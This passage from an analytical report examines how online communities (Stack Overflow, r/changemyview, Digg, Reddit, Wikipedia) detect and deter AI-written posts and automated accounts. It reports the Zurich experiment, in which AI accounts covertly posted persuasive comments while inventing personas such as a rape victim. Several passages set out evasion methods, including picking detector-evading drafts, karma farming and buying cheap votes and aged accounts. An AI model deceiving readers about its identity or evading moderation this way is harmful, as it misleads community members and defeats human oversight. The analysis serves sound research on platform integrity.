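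The indicators stayed secret at the moderators' request, since anyone who knew them could write answers that avoided them. As a result, honest members can't tell what might get them suspended or check whether the indicators work. The requirement to explain decisions to staff partly replaces public scrutiny. One moderator wrote that, apart from the length of suspensions, things were "pretty much back" to how they had been.

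### Did the ban work?

Burtch and colleagues ran their detector on answers posted around the time of the ban. It flagged 1–2% of answers posted before ChatGPT's release, and those flags must have been almost entirely errors. It flagged 3.5% of answers posted in the days after the release. The share fell when the ban began, then appeared to climb again. They concluded that the site couldn't effectively enforce the ban.

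*Unraveling the Impact*, a paper in the journal *Information Systems Research*, estimates the effect of Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT-generated answers by comparing the site with AskProgramming, a Reddit forum that had no such ban. The estimated effect is the change on Stack Overflow minus the change on the forum (a difference-in-differences design). The paper reports that answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive in tone, and received more upvotes. Members also posted fewer questions and answers, and a further analysis pointed to fewer first-time contributors.

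The paper's explanation is that people who can't use AI, or don't want others to think they used it, work harder to show what they know. A scenario-based experiment with 440 participants and a separate comparison around Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT both support this explanation. The experiment is the better evidence because the researchers controlled whether the imagined site restricted AI.

The fall in contributions is harder to attribute to the ban. ChatGPT had come out five days earlier, and Burtch and colleagues estimate that it reduced questions on Stack Overflow by about 18% over four months. The comparison with Reddit removes that effect only if ChatGPT drew people away from both places equally. The 30-minute wait for new users began around the same time and could also have reduced first-time contributions. Higher upvotes don't contradict the rise in negative scores that Burtch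 and colleagues found, because their study compared Stack Overflow with its own previous year and looked only at whether a score was negative.

Other Stack Exchange sites adopted bans at different times, which allows a comparison between sites with and without one. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) labels an answer machine-written if a detector rates that as more than 90% likely. After a ban, communities that adopted it had significantly fewer of these answers than communities without one, but still had some. The detector's errors mostly cancel out if it wrongly flags human answers equally often in both groups, but not if a ban leads people to disguise ChatGPT's style. In that case, the detected share falls further than the real one.

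*Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026), a more cautious study, tracks 56 words typical of language models through 3.8 million answers on 170 sites, from January 2019 to March 2024. The words' spread varied with how often a site's members had edited their own answers before ChatGPT. Editing by other members explained little additional variation, so there is no sign that active volunteer editors accounted for the differences between sites. Many of the sites had bans, but the data can't show what effect the bans had because there is no comparison set of sites known to have none.

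### The site by 2026

*SOGPTSpotter* (February 2026) reports that Stack Overflow's ban was still in place and presents a detector built for the site. The detector learns from sets of three texts: a human answer, a ChatGPT answer and a reference answer. It outperformed general-purpose tools such as GPTZero, and Stack Overflow moderators used its recommendations to find and remove suspected ChatGPT answers. The removals show that moderators found the tool useful, but not how often it was right, because nobody knew who had written the answers.

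By then moderators had much less to moderate. Monthly questions peaked at roughly 200,000 around 2014 and had fallen to early-2009 levels by May 2025. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero*, from January 2026, gives about 300 for the latest month, though that count may cover only part of the month. The decline began before ChatGPT's release and accelerated after it.

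With so few questions, a newcomer has little chance to earn a thousand upvotes, whether by hand or with a language model. This makes the site harder to infiltrate now by answering questions, but it also leaves few ways to replace the members who passed 10,000 points years ago and still have their moderation tools.

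## r/changemyview: AI accounts in a closely moderated forum

r/changemyview is a debating forum on Reddit with nearly 4 million users. Members post an opinion they are willing to reconsider, and other members argue against it. They can't test an argument the way Stack Overflow users can test an answer by running the code. A poster who changes their mind awards the persuasive comment a "delta" (∆), so deltas act as a local reputation alongside karma.

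The moderators forbid undisclosed AI content and bots. A team from the University of Zurich knowingly broke that rule from November 2024 to March 2025 to learn how persuasive language models are when readers don't know a model wrote the text. The team told the moderators about the experiment in March, and the CMV Mod Team (2025) told members in a post, *META*, on 26 April.

### The experiment

The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, then assigned each one at random to one of three conditions:

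- **Generic:** the model saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalization:** the model also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community Aligned:** the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on comments that had already earned deltas.

The first two conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In every condition, the software generated 16 candidate replies and a model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked that the winner wasn't harmful, and a semi-automated account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

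The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped every post that somebody later deleted, which left 478.

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community Aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

Profiling the poster made no measurable difference, and comments that imitated the forum's past winners did worse than those that didn't. The accounts gathered over 10,000 karma. According to the researchers, users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments.

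### Good text, suspicious accounts

The researchers said they launched 34 accounts and that Reddit shadowbanned 21 of them within two weeks, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). A Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company hadn't known about the experiment. Both statements can be true, because a filter can flag an account as fake without identifying who runs it.

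The members' approval is also compatible with Reddit's bans. Members judged the comments, while Reddit can also see how an account signed up, which device and network it uses and what it does elsewhere on the site. Reddit hasn't disclosed how it detected the 21 accounts, but it probably wasn't by their writing. The same software wrote for all 34 accounts, and the remaining 13 went on to post roughly a hundred comments each. A filter that could recognise the text within two weeks should have caught them over the following months. Alternatively, Reddit's filters may be more lenient towards accounts with good karma, in which case the members' votes helped protect the 13.

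The timing of the bans doesn't fit the constant removal rate assumed in the break-even formula earlier in this report. Losing 21 of 34 accounts in two weeks is a rate of about 6.6% a day, and at that rate probably none would have lasted four months. The bans instead acted as an upfront cost, because the researchers had to create 2.6 accounts for each one they kept. That would raise the effective cost of a $2 account to about $5, after which the account could run undisturbed.

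The surviving accounts were also inconspicuous. The researchers put their output at 10 to 15 comments a day, compared with about 7,000 posts a day across the forum. The total of roughly 1,700 comments over four months implies that this figure covers all 13 accounts, or about one comment per account per day. An operator who posted more often would be easier to notice.

The researchers handed over a list of their accounts, so this is one of the few cases where detection can be measured against a known number of fakes. Reddit missed 13 of them, and *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, a University of Melbourne commentary in Pursuit, calls the reason an unanswered question.

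### How far to trust the result

The biggest statistical worry is the deleted posts, which made up 55% of the sample. Someone who deletes a post may be less likely to have awarded a delta, so dropping these posts could inflate the success rate. The researchers don't say in the abstract whether they also dropped deleted posts from the human baseline.

If the three groups were equal in size, the 478 comments earned about 70 deltas. Pessimistically counting all the deleted posts as failures gives 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%. The news site The Decoder reported 137 deltas for all 1,783 comments posted, or 7.7%. Both rates are more than twice the human baseline, so the accounts probably did beat the average commenter, but perhaps not by the factor of three to six that the researchers reported.

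Shadowbans would have had the opposite effect, since a comment nobody can see can't earn a delta. They also weaken the claim that nobody noticed the AI, because members had no chance to notice those comments.

The forum's rules are another reason to doubt that claim. When the moderators announced the experiment, they reassured members that Rule 3 didn't prevent them from discussing the fake accounts under that post. This implies that accusing someone of being an AI in an ordinary thread could break the rule, so some members may have suspected AI and kept quiet. However, members could have reported their suspicions privately to the moderators, who didn't know about the experiment either.

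The researchers said they wrote none of the comments, but a person read each one and could have stopped an obvious blunder, so the result applies to models with a human checker. At one minute each, checking 1,783 comments takes about 30 hours, which is a modest amount of work for a determined operator.

Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, raised the more fundamental objection that the experiment may have compared debaters who could make up a life story with debaters who mostly stuck to their own. The prompts prohibited the models from lying about facts but allowed them to invent a persona with past experiences, and a human who invented stories might have done just as well.

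After the disclosure, Reddit let the moderators release an archive of 1,532 comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed in *How Far Did They Go?* In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity, such as lawyer, immigrant or survivor. About 65% appealed to personal experience, 75% cited outside sources and 93% disagreed with or corrected the poster. In earlier studies of human arguments on the forum, most comments made no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and checked samples by hand. The archive doesn't record which experimental condition produced each comment, so it can't be used to determine whether the invented identities were why comments earned deltas.

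Members may have missed the pattern because the 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so a reader usually saw only one at a time. The pattern is plain in the full archive, where even the comments' lengths are oddly similar, with half between 200 and 256 words.

The researchers never published a full paper, so outsiders can't check the analysis by condition. The experiment also used models from 2024, so its delta rates shouldn't be read as estimates for current models.

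### The dispute over consent

The researchers argued that the experiment could show how people would respond to real manipulators only if people didn't know about it, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule. After the backlash, they apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data.

The moderators said they would have refused permission. They objected to accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and noted that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum. They also said the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" approved by the ethics commission to personalised ones without consulting it again. Posters had not given informed consent, but the prompt used to profile them stated that they had "provided informed consent", according to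 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The university said its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but told the moderators that the project yielded important insights and that its risks were minimal. It later promised stricter reviews and consultation with communities beforehand. Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the remaining accounts and announced legal demands.

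In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University expressed concern for the forum, asking whether its members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't.

### Can people recognise AI-written text?

The researchers saw the members' silence as confirmation that people struggle to recognise AI-written text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises early studies by Clark and colleagues and by Jakesch and colleagues that support this view. Participants couldn't reliably tell AI-written text from human writing, and many relied on misleading cues, such as assuming that personal pronouns indicate a human author. The Zurich accounts' invented life stories would have contained many such pronouns.

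Later work found that some people are much better than others at spotting AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), people judged English non-fiction articles, half of them AI-written. On the first 60, four people who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five people who often used the models for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and flagged about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

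Two of the models in that study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also wrote comments for the Zurich accounts. Experienced readers could therefore recognise articles by these models around the time r/changemyview users were rewarding the models' comments. But those readers knew that some of the articles were AI-written and were paid to identify them. They also read whole articles rather than forum comments, and Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts.

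One of the five experts caught only 17% of the articles by a newer model, o1-Pro, and none when the researchers prompted the model to sound more human. The majority vote flagged none of the 150 human articles, but with a sample that small, the true false positive rate could be as high as 2%. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) covered several languages and about 9,000 examples, and found that frequent users of language models were right 87.6% of the time.

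More recent studies of the general public are still discouraging. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, covering text, images and voices. In 17 of them, the researchers were not confident that people did better than chance. In one of these, 565 people judged whether social media accounts were bots and performed at about chance level.

However, Ramos's method tends to hide small groups of skilled readers. He based his margins of error on the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each one read. Two raters of university applications who were 97% and 99% accurate therefore don't count as reliably better than chance.

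Members of r/changemyview had no warning that they might be talking to an AI, and one small study in the review suggests that such a warning helps people recognize one. Participants who knew that their conversation partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. Only 21 people took part, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Moderators, by contrast, may spend hours looking for AI. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments about news texts and couldn't distinguish human from AI writing. After about 30 items, accuracy fell and participants increasingly labelled texts fake. Moderators might likewise suspect more users as they tire.

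People also seem to find truthful AI text harder to recognise than false AI text. Participants in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) recognised 58.6% of the false AI texts as AI-written, but only 44.6% of the truthful ones. An operator who builds an account's reputation with accurate, harmless comments would be posting the kind of AI text that readers are less likely to recognise.

### Using models to find models

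Language models have become much better at recognising AI-written text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single document and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. That matched Pangram 4.1, a specialised detector whose maker employs one of the paper's authors. GPT-4o, from 2024, was only 55% accurate at judging who wrote the prose.

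The error rate may be higher on new writing. Among recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human, the leading models flagged 0.5% to 5% as AI. Some of those articles may have been AI-written, so these figures could overstate the errors.

The difference matters a lot for a forum the size of r/changemyview. The table is based on an assumed 7,000 comments a day, 12 of them automated, and a detector that catches 97% of the automated comments.

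| Human comments wrongly flagged | False flags per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.7 | 94% |
| 0.5% | 35 | 25% |
| 5% | 349 | 3% |

The documents in the study averaged 751 words, while the Zurich comments had a median of 226, so a detector would probably do worse on the forum. Moderators could compensate by looking at several comments from each account. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human comments and its errors are independent, an honest member has about a 0.1% chance of having two or more of ten comments flagged. As on Stack Overflow, though, the errors probably aren't independent.

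Reddit can afford GPT-6.1 Sol more easily than volunteers can. Desai and colleagues put its cost at $27 per 1,000 documents, so 7,000 documents a day would cost about $190.

An operator can use the same models to avoid detection. The Zurich software generated 16 drafts and had a model choose the most persuasive, but the model could instead choose one likely to get past a detector. If each draft has an independent 3% chance of passing, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the 16 will. Drafts by the same model are probably alike, which would lower that figure, but the operator can generate more drafts.

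Using these models also puts honest members' anonymity at risk. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments by Redditors with more than 500 posts in the past year. Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of the accounts with no earlier activity in the forum where they were commenting. Long-standing members are therefore easier to identify than newly created automated accounts, which have no history to match.

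## Digg and Reddit in 2026: votes and accounts across a whole site

Reddit consists of tens of thousands of forums, called subreddits, such as r/changemyview. Members' votes rank the posts, volunteers moderate each subreddit, and the company polices accounts and votes across the whole site. Digg, once a rival, tried to build a similar site almost from scratch in early 2026 and gave up after two months.

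### Digg's two months

Kevin Rose founded Digg in 2004. The site once had around 40 million visitors a month (Singh, 2026, *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge*). Rose later bought it back with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. The new site's open beta began on 14 January 2026, and the site shut down on 14 March (TechSpot, 2026).

Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, explained the site's closure in *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026). Spammers noticed at once that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, and within hours the staff were dealing with sophisticated automated accounts. The staff banned tens of thousands of accounts, using both their own tools and outside vendors' tools, but still couldn't trust that the votes and comments were real.

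Reddit removes more accounts than that on an average day, so the number of bots can't have been the whole problem. Their proportion of all accounts probably mattered more. If 10,000 automated accounts get past the filters, they make up a fifth of all accounts on a site with 40,000 real members, but 1% on a site with 990,000.

A new site also has no records. Making newcomers wait before their votes count works if established members can vote in the meantime, but on Digg's first day nearly everyone was a newcomer. Strict limits on newcomers would have silenced the people Digg was trying to attract. Unlike most new sites, Digg was also worth spamming from the start, because it still had the standing with Google that its former community had earned.

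Mezzell also blamed competition, saying Digg had underestimated people's loyalty to their existing communities and how hard it would be to get them to move and bring others along. This would have made the bot problem worse, since bots cast a larger share of the votes when fewer real people take part.

It also makes it hard to tell how much the bots contributed to the failure. Mezzell gave no count of real members, false votes or accounts the vendors missed, and a company announcing layoffs has some reason to stress a problem that affects the whole internet. His statement is better evidence that Digg couldn't verify its votes than that most of them were false.

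Digg returned later in 2026 as an AI news aggregator, still in early testing, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. Tech Edition's *Digg returns with a new focus on AI news aggregation* points out that Rose didn't explain in his announcement how the company would prevent the same thing from happening again.

### What Reddit's moderators can see

Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 volunteer moderators in the summer of 2023 who together ran more than 100 subreddits, the largest with over 32 million subscribers. The researchers recruited from subreddits that restrict AI-generated content, so the interviews don't represent moderators who have no objection to it. Only 4% of subreddits had rules about AI at the time, though 20% of the largest 1% did.

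The moderators looked for signs of AI use in the text and in how an account behaved. They described AI-written answers as vague, heavily hedged and often beside the point, and one moderator of r/AskHistorians mentioned fake citations. Some also used detection software, but no tool was reliable enough to rely on alone. Lloyd and colleagues call the moderators' own methods time-consuming and inaccurate.

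Most of these textual cues are faults in the writing, so moderators who rely on them will mainly catch bad AI writing. They can't tell from what they catch how much good AI writing they miss. The problem has probably grown since 2023, because newer models make fewer of these mistakes.

A moderator of r/news worried most about organised use of AI for political or commercial ends, which could create "a veneer of legitimacy for bad actors". That moderator described an attempt to sway a news story with accounts that had built up karma through automated commenting. Many subreddits use karma to decide who may post, so automated comments can earn an account the right to post there. Moderators of r/AskHistorians faced an attack by bots using ChatGPT and had to ask Reddit's staff to stop it, since the staff can see and do things that volunteers can't.

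Two of the 15 moderated r/changemyview, and the researchers rated both as having low concern. One expected AI to make trolling easier but thought the team would cope, because trolls on the forum were not hard to spot. The University of Zurich's accounts began posting there a little over a year later. They didn't behave like trolls, so the team's ability to spot trolls was little help.

The moderators also disagreed about which uses of AI to allow. One at r/AskHistorians would accept an answer that a German-speaking historian had written and then translated with ChatGPT. At r/WritingPrompts, where members practise writing fiction, any use of AI leads to a ban. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would therefore flag some posts that moderators would accept.

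### The company's filters

Reddit's own software uses information that moderators don't have. It checks for suspicious signals when someone creates an account. After the account starts posting, language models check for coordinated behaviour and artificial hype that older systems missed. Other software revokes votes that it classifies as inauthentic. Moderators can also turn on filters for their own subreddits, including one based on an account's reputation and one for ban evasion.

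Reddit announced in July 2026 that each day it identifies about 25,000 new spam posts and comments, revokes nearly 2 million votes and blocks 23 million views of spam, according to *Reddit's AI Spam Crackdown Turns Forum Seeding Into A Brand Safety Risk*, by the marketing agency TechWyse. Reddit also removes about 100,000 accounts a day. PPC Land (2026), a site that covers online advertising, added a note to its report that this is a long-standing rate, not a new crackdown.

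The number of accounts Reddit removes, like Meta's totals, is a poor measure of how many remain. If a script opens a thousand accounts and Reddit deletes each one at sign-up, the number still rises by a thousand. Reddit says it removes the "vast majority" of bad bots and spam, but no outsider can check that.

Reddit counted 2.2 billion posts and comments from July to December 2025, or about 12 million a day, so the 25,000 caught each day would be roughly 0.2% of the total. This could mean that spam is rare or that the filters miss most of it. Reddit attributes the growth in detected spam to better tools rather than a meaningful increase in spam, but the count alone is consistent with either explanation. The 23 million blocked views, about 920 for each post or comment caught, are necessarily an estimate because those views never happened.

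Reddit also announced that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20% in the first quarter of 2026, but reports disagree about which earlier period this was compared with. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI*, a Bloomberg story, and Social Media Today both describe a year-over-year fall, while TechWyse compares January to March with the previous three months. TechWyse's version is probably right, because it is more specific and includes a further 10–15% drop in exposure to spam accounts that the others omit, but the conflict remains unresolved. A 20% fall over a year averages only about 5% a quarter, whereas a 20% fall every quarter would add up to 59% over a year. On either reading, the measure can cover only spam that Reddit eventually recognised.

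Two older cases roughly show how many well-made accounts the routine filters catch. In 2018 Reddit banned 944 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran online influence campaigns. Routine moderation had removed 145 (51%) of the 282 that had earned any karma before the investigation began, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). On r/changemyview, Reddit shadowbanned 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts (62%). The Russian figure may be too high because it leaves out any accounts that the investigation also missed. Both cases predate the language-model filters of 2026.

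### How much the volunteers do

Volunteer moderators removed more than 81 million posts and comments in the second half of 2025, just over half of the about 154 million removed from the site. That total includes posts and comments that their own writers deleted, so moderators' share of removals by someone other than the writer must be higher.

But automated tools carried out 68.6% of the moderators' removals. Moderators made the other 25 million or so by hand, which is about 138,000 a day and a sixth of the 154 million.

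The automated removals still reflect volunteers' judgment, because volunteers choose the tools and write many of the rules. But a rule that blocks accounts with little karma will let through a post from an account that has farmed karma, while a person reading the post might remove it. Many removals have nothing to do with bots, since moderators also take down off-topic and badly formatted posts.

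Reddit's staff handle complaints about moderators, and the site has nothing like Slashdot's meta-moderation. In the same six months, staff investigated and acted on 878 reports under the site's code of conduct for moderators. A moderator who quietly approves a client's posts would be hard to catch this way, because somebody has to notice and complain first.

### What votes and accounts cost

The market for votes and accounts gives some outside evidence about Reddit's defences. Novaknown collected sellers' advertised prices on 2 November 2026:

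| Item | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| One upvote | $0.02 |
| New account | $0.093 |
| Account registered in 2022 | $0.555 |
| Comment posted from an aged account | $0.20 |
| Post from an account with at least 500 karma | $15 |

An account about four years old costs only 46 cents more than a new one, which weakens any rule that relies on account age. According to PPC Land, moderators complained that bot farms were using a new privacy setting to hide their accounts' posting histories, one of the main things moderators used to check suspicious accounts. One moderator proposed requiring accounts to be a year old before they could hide their histories, to make bot farming more expensive. At these prices, the rule would add less than 50 cents to the cost of each account.

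A post from an account with karma costs far more than a comment or a vote. The seller may be charging for the risk of losing the account, since a promotional post is easier to notice than an upvote. If so, moderation raises the price of planting a post, even though it has not made old accounts expensive.

Novaknown estimates that 20 upvotes, costing 40 cents, can lift a planted post into the range that chatbots tend to quote. Some of those votes won't last. If Reddit revokes a share r of them, the cost of 20 lasting votes is 20 × $0.02 / (1 − r):

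| Share of bought votes revoked | Cost of 20 lasting votes |
|---|---|
| None | $0.40 |
| 50% | $0.80 |
| 90% | $4 |
| 99% | $40 |

Even if Reddit revoked nine in ten bought votes, a company selling a $50 product would hardly notice the cost. This calculation leaves out any other harm to the buyer, and a burst of revoked votes could lead Reddit to the post and the accounts that voted for it. How quickly Reddit detects bought votes therefore matters as well as what share it detects.

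Advertised prices don't prove that the goods work. The best check would be to buy votes and see how many survive, as Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did with engagement on seven platforms, not including Reddit.

### Planted marketing on r/biohackers

Marketers have a new reason to pay for recommendations on Reddit, because chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini often cite its discussions. A recommendation that few members read can still reach people who ask a chatbot what to buy.

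In the spring of 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and self-experimentation, concluded that sellers of peptides and hormone replacement therapy were using fake posts there to influence AI search. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) describes the method as the moderators understood it. An account posts a vague but engaging question that doesn't mention a product. Real members join in, which makes the discussion more visible to AI systems. Other accounts then bring up the brand in what looks like ordinary conversation.

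Many of the accounts had established posting histories, and some may have belonged to real people whom companies paid or rewarded. The moderators relied on recognising patterns across posts and worried about punishing genuine members. They eventually banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone therapy and moved those discussions into weekly threads, leaving fewer places to plant a brand name and fewer pages to check. This also made the forum less useful for honest members who want to discuss these treatments.

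The evidence that companies ran these campaigns is the moderators' judgment, and they could have mistaken some enthusiastic customers for marketers. But some people in this business describe it openly. Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM creates Reddit content to get brands into chatbots' answers, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the startup's posts within a day. Reddit later removed some of those posts, so she kept publishing new ones at regular intervals to replace any that Reddit took down.

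A marketer's planted post only has to stay up until a chatbot reads it, so removing it after a week may barely reduce what the marketer earns. The break-even calculation at the start of this report assumed steady daily earnings, but a planted post can earn most of its value on the first day. This makes filtering posts before publication much more valuable than removing them later.

Ahmed also said that some clients had benefited from creating their own subreddits on niche topics, because whoever creates a subreddit becomes its moderator. The client then doesn't need karma from an existing community and can decide which comments stay. Reddit's staff are the main check on this. Spam accounted for 76.7% of their subreddit bans in the second half of 2025, though the company doesn't report how many of those subreddits were marketing projects.

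### Labels and human checks

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, set out a policy on automated accounts in *Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)* (2026). The policy allows useful bots if they carry an [App] label. Suspicious accounts may have to show that a person is behind them, but most users will never face this check.

The labels moved from individual posts to account profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Software built on Reddit's developer platform gets one label, and other automated accounts that developers register or Reddit identifies get another. Reddit later added the registration requirement to its sitewide rules. The same update banned using scripts or AI agents to create accounts, so an operator who is allowed to run a labelled bot still can't use a script to open a hundred of them.

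Honest developers will register their bots, but a marketer who wants a bot to pass for a satisfied customer won't. Huffman told users to assume that anyone without a label is human. If they take that advice, unregistered bots could become more convincing than before. The protection the label gives therefore depends on how many unregistered bots Reddit finds.

When an account's behaviour looks automated, for example because it posts too fast, Reddit can ask for one of three kinds of proof:

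- **A passkey** is a login credential stored on a device, which the owner typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. It shows that somebody probably did something, but the same person can do it for many accounts.
- **A biometric service** such as World ID can show that someone is a unique individual. World ID's best-known method uses a device called the Orb to scan a person's irises.
- **A government ID service** checks official documents. Huffman called this the least secure, least private and least preferred option, for countries where the law requires it.

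Passkeys are the weakest of these against an operator with many accounts. If one confirmation takes ten seconds, a person could approve 1,000 accounts in less than three hours. The check would still stop fully unattended software and add some work for each account, but Reddit couldn't tell from it that all 1,000 accounts belong to the same person.

Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed, since each had a researcher behind it. They probably would have passed a passkey check, but a biometric check that allowed one account per person would have seriously hindered a small team running 13 accounts. Either check would have mattered only if Reddit had suspected the accounts.

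The main risk for honest users is being mistaken for bots. Reddit had about 121 million daily users at the end of 2025. If its software wrongly suspected one in a thousand of them, more than 120,000 people would have to prove they are human. PPC Land describes a user who lost her account after Instagram mistook her for a bot. She sent videos of herself but still failed to get it back.

Huffman also wants Reddit's software to learn from users' reports, including comments that call another member a bot. These could provide evidence that subreddits currently discourage. For example, r/changemyview's rules seem to have restricted such accusations, and a moderator of a political subreddit told Lloyd and colleagues that calling someone a bot was uncivil. But a group could use false reports to trigger checks on people whose opinions it dislikes, and an operator with many accounts could file many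 such reports. PPC Land found no specific safeguards against this in Huffman's post.

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to count people without finding out who they are. A government or another trusted organisation would issue at most one credential to each eligible person after checking, for example, an official document or a biometric scan. The person could use the credential on many websites. Each site would learn that the holder is a real person whom the issuer has counted once, but not the person's name. The sites couldn't match up the person's activity even if they cooperated with one another and the issuer.

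This is close to the once-in-a-lifetime identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed in 2001. One way to build it starts with a secret number s on the person's device. The device combines s with the name of the site to produce a pseudonym:

P = H(s, site)

H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. The same person always produces the same P on Reddit, so Reddit can recognise a second attempt to register. On Digg the person produces a different P, and nobody can connect the two without knowing s. The device also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the site that P comes from one of the secrets registered with the issuer, but not which one.

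The number of accounts one person can hold depends on how many issuers a site accepts. If Reddit accepted five issuers and allowed two accounts for each credential, one person could hold ten accounts. An operator who wanted 1,000 would need the credentials of at least 100 people. That would limit operators much more than a price of 9 cents per account does, though they could steal credentials or pay people to lend theirs.

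Bans would also be harder to evade. An operator who loses a bought account can replace it for a few cents, but a person whose pseudonym Reddit has banned can't get another one for Reddit from the same issuer. The privacy protection limits this benefit to a single site, because it prevents Digg from connecting its pseudonyms with Reddit's. An operator banned from Reddit could still use the same borrowed credential on Digg.

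#### The privacy case

The argument for personhood credentials is that they would reveal much less about people than the alternatives. As automated accounts become harder to recognise, sites may otherwise demand official documents or collect more data about how people type, browse and move between devices. With a credential, people who need anonymity, such as those asking about an illness or criticising an employer, could show that they are real without giving a name.

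The objections concern the issuers as much as the cryptography. An issuer can refuse or withdraw credentials, and a hostile government could use this power to shut people out of many sites at once. People who lack documents or are afraid to approach the issuer could lose access to sites that now ask only for an email address. Adler and colleagues discuss these dangers themselves and argue for having several issuers and limiting their power. More issuers would make exclusion less likely but would also let each person hold more accounts.

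The formula could also let Reddit connect accounts that a person wants to keep separate. A woman who uses one Reddit account for her profession and another for questions about her health would produce the same P for both. A better design includes a counter from 1 to k in the calculation, which gives each person k unconnected pseudonyms per site. Reddit would then know that nobody has more than k accounts per credential, but not which accounts belong to the same person.

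No credential can prevent people from being identified by their writing. Desai and colleagues found that a 2026 model could name the author of most comments by very active Redditors, and similar methods might connect pseudonyms on different sites. Many people may not trust a promise of anonymity anyway. Several Reddit users said they would leave if the site made ID checks mandatory, however carefully the company designed them.

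#### Verified people, machine-written text

Like other forms of human verification, a credential can't stop a verified person from having a model write every post. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for AI agents acting on their behalf.

Huffman's policy makes the same distinction. Reddit wants a person behind each account but leaves AI-written text to the individual subreddits. Moderators at r/WritingPrompts would still have to work out which stories verified members had written themselves. On r/biohackers, a credential would limit how many accounts a seller could run, but it wouldn't stop the seller from paying real customers to recommend the product.

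Personhood credentials protect votes better than they protect text, but they don't make the votes independent. Suppose 100 verified people vote on a post. Seventy decide for themselves and reject it 42 to 28. The other 30 let the same language model vote for them, and it approves. The post passes 58 to 42, although every voter is a real person who voted only once.

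## Wikipedia: editing rights, volunteer patrols and an AI agent

Wikipedia's members write and correct articles directly and settle disputes by discussion. Readers don't vote on the content, so nobody can push a claim to the top of an article by buying upvotes. English Wikipedia also has no karma. Its software grants editing rights according to an account's age and number of edits, and volunteers deal with the bad edits that get through.

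### Rights that come with activity

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, even without an account. An account more than four days old with at least 10 edits becomes "autoconfirmed". This lets its owner create articles directly, rename pages, upload files and edit lightly protected pages, according to Wikipedia's page on user access levels. After 30 days and 500 edits, the account becomes "extended confirmed" and can edit articles that administrators have closed to newer accounts. In Wikipedia's request for comment on the extended confirmed definition (2025), an editor proposed raising the 30 days to 90, but Wikipedia's rough guide to extended confirmed protection still listed 30 days in March 2026.

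Both thresholds measure activity. Unlike Stack Overflow's reputation points, edits count without anyone else's approval. If small corrections take a person three minutes each, 500 of them take 25 hours. Software making 17 a day can reach 500 in a month at very little cost. Extending the wait to 90 days would delay the software by two months without adding any work.

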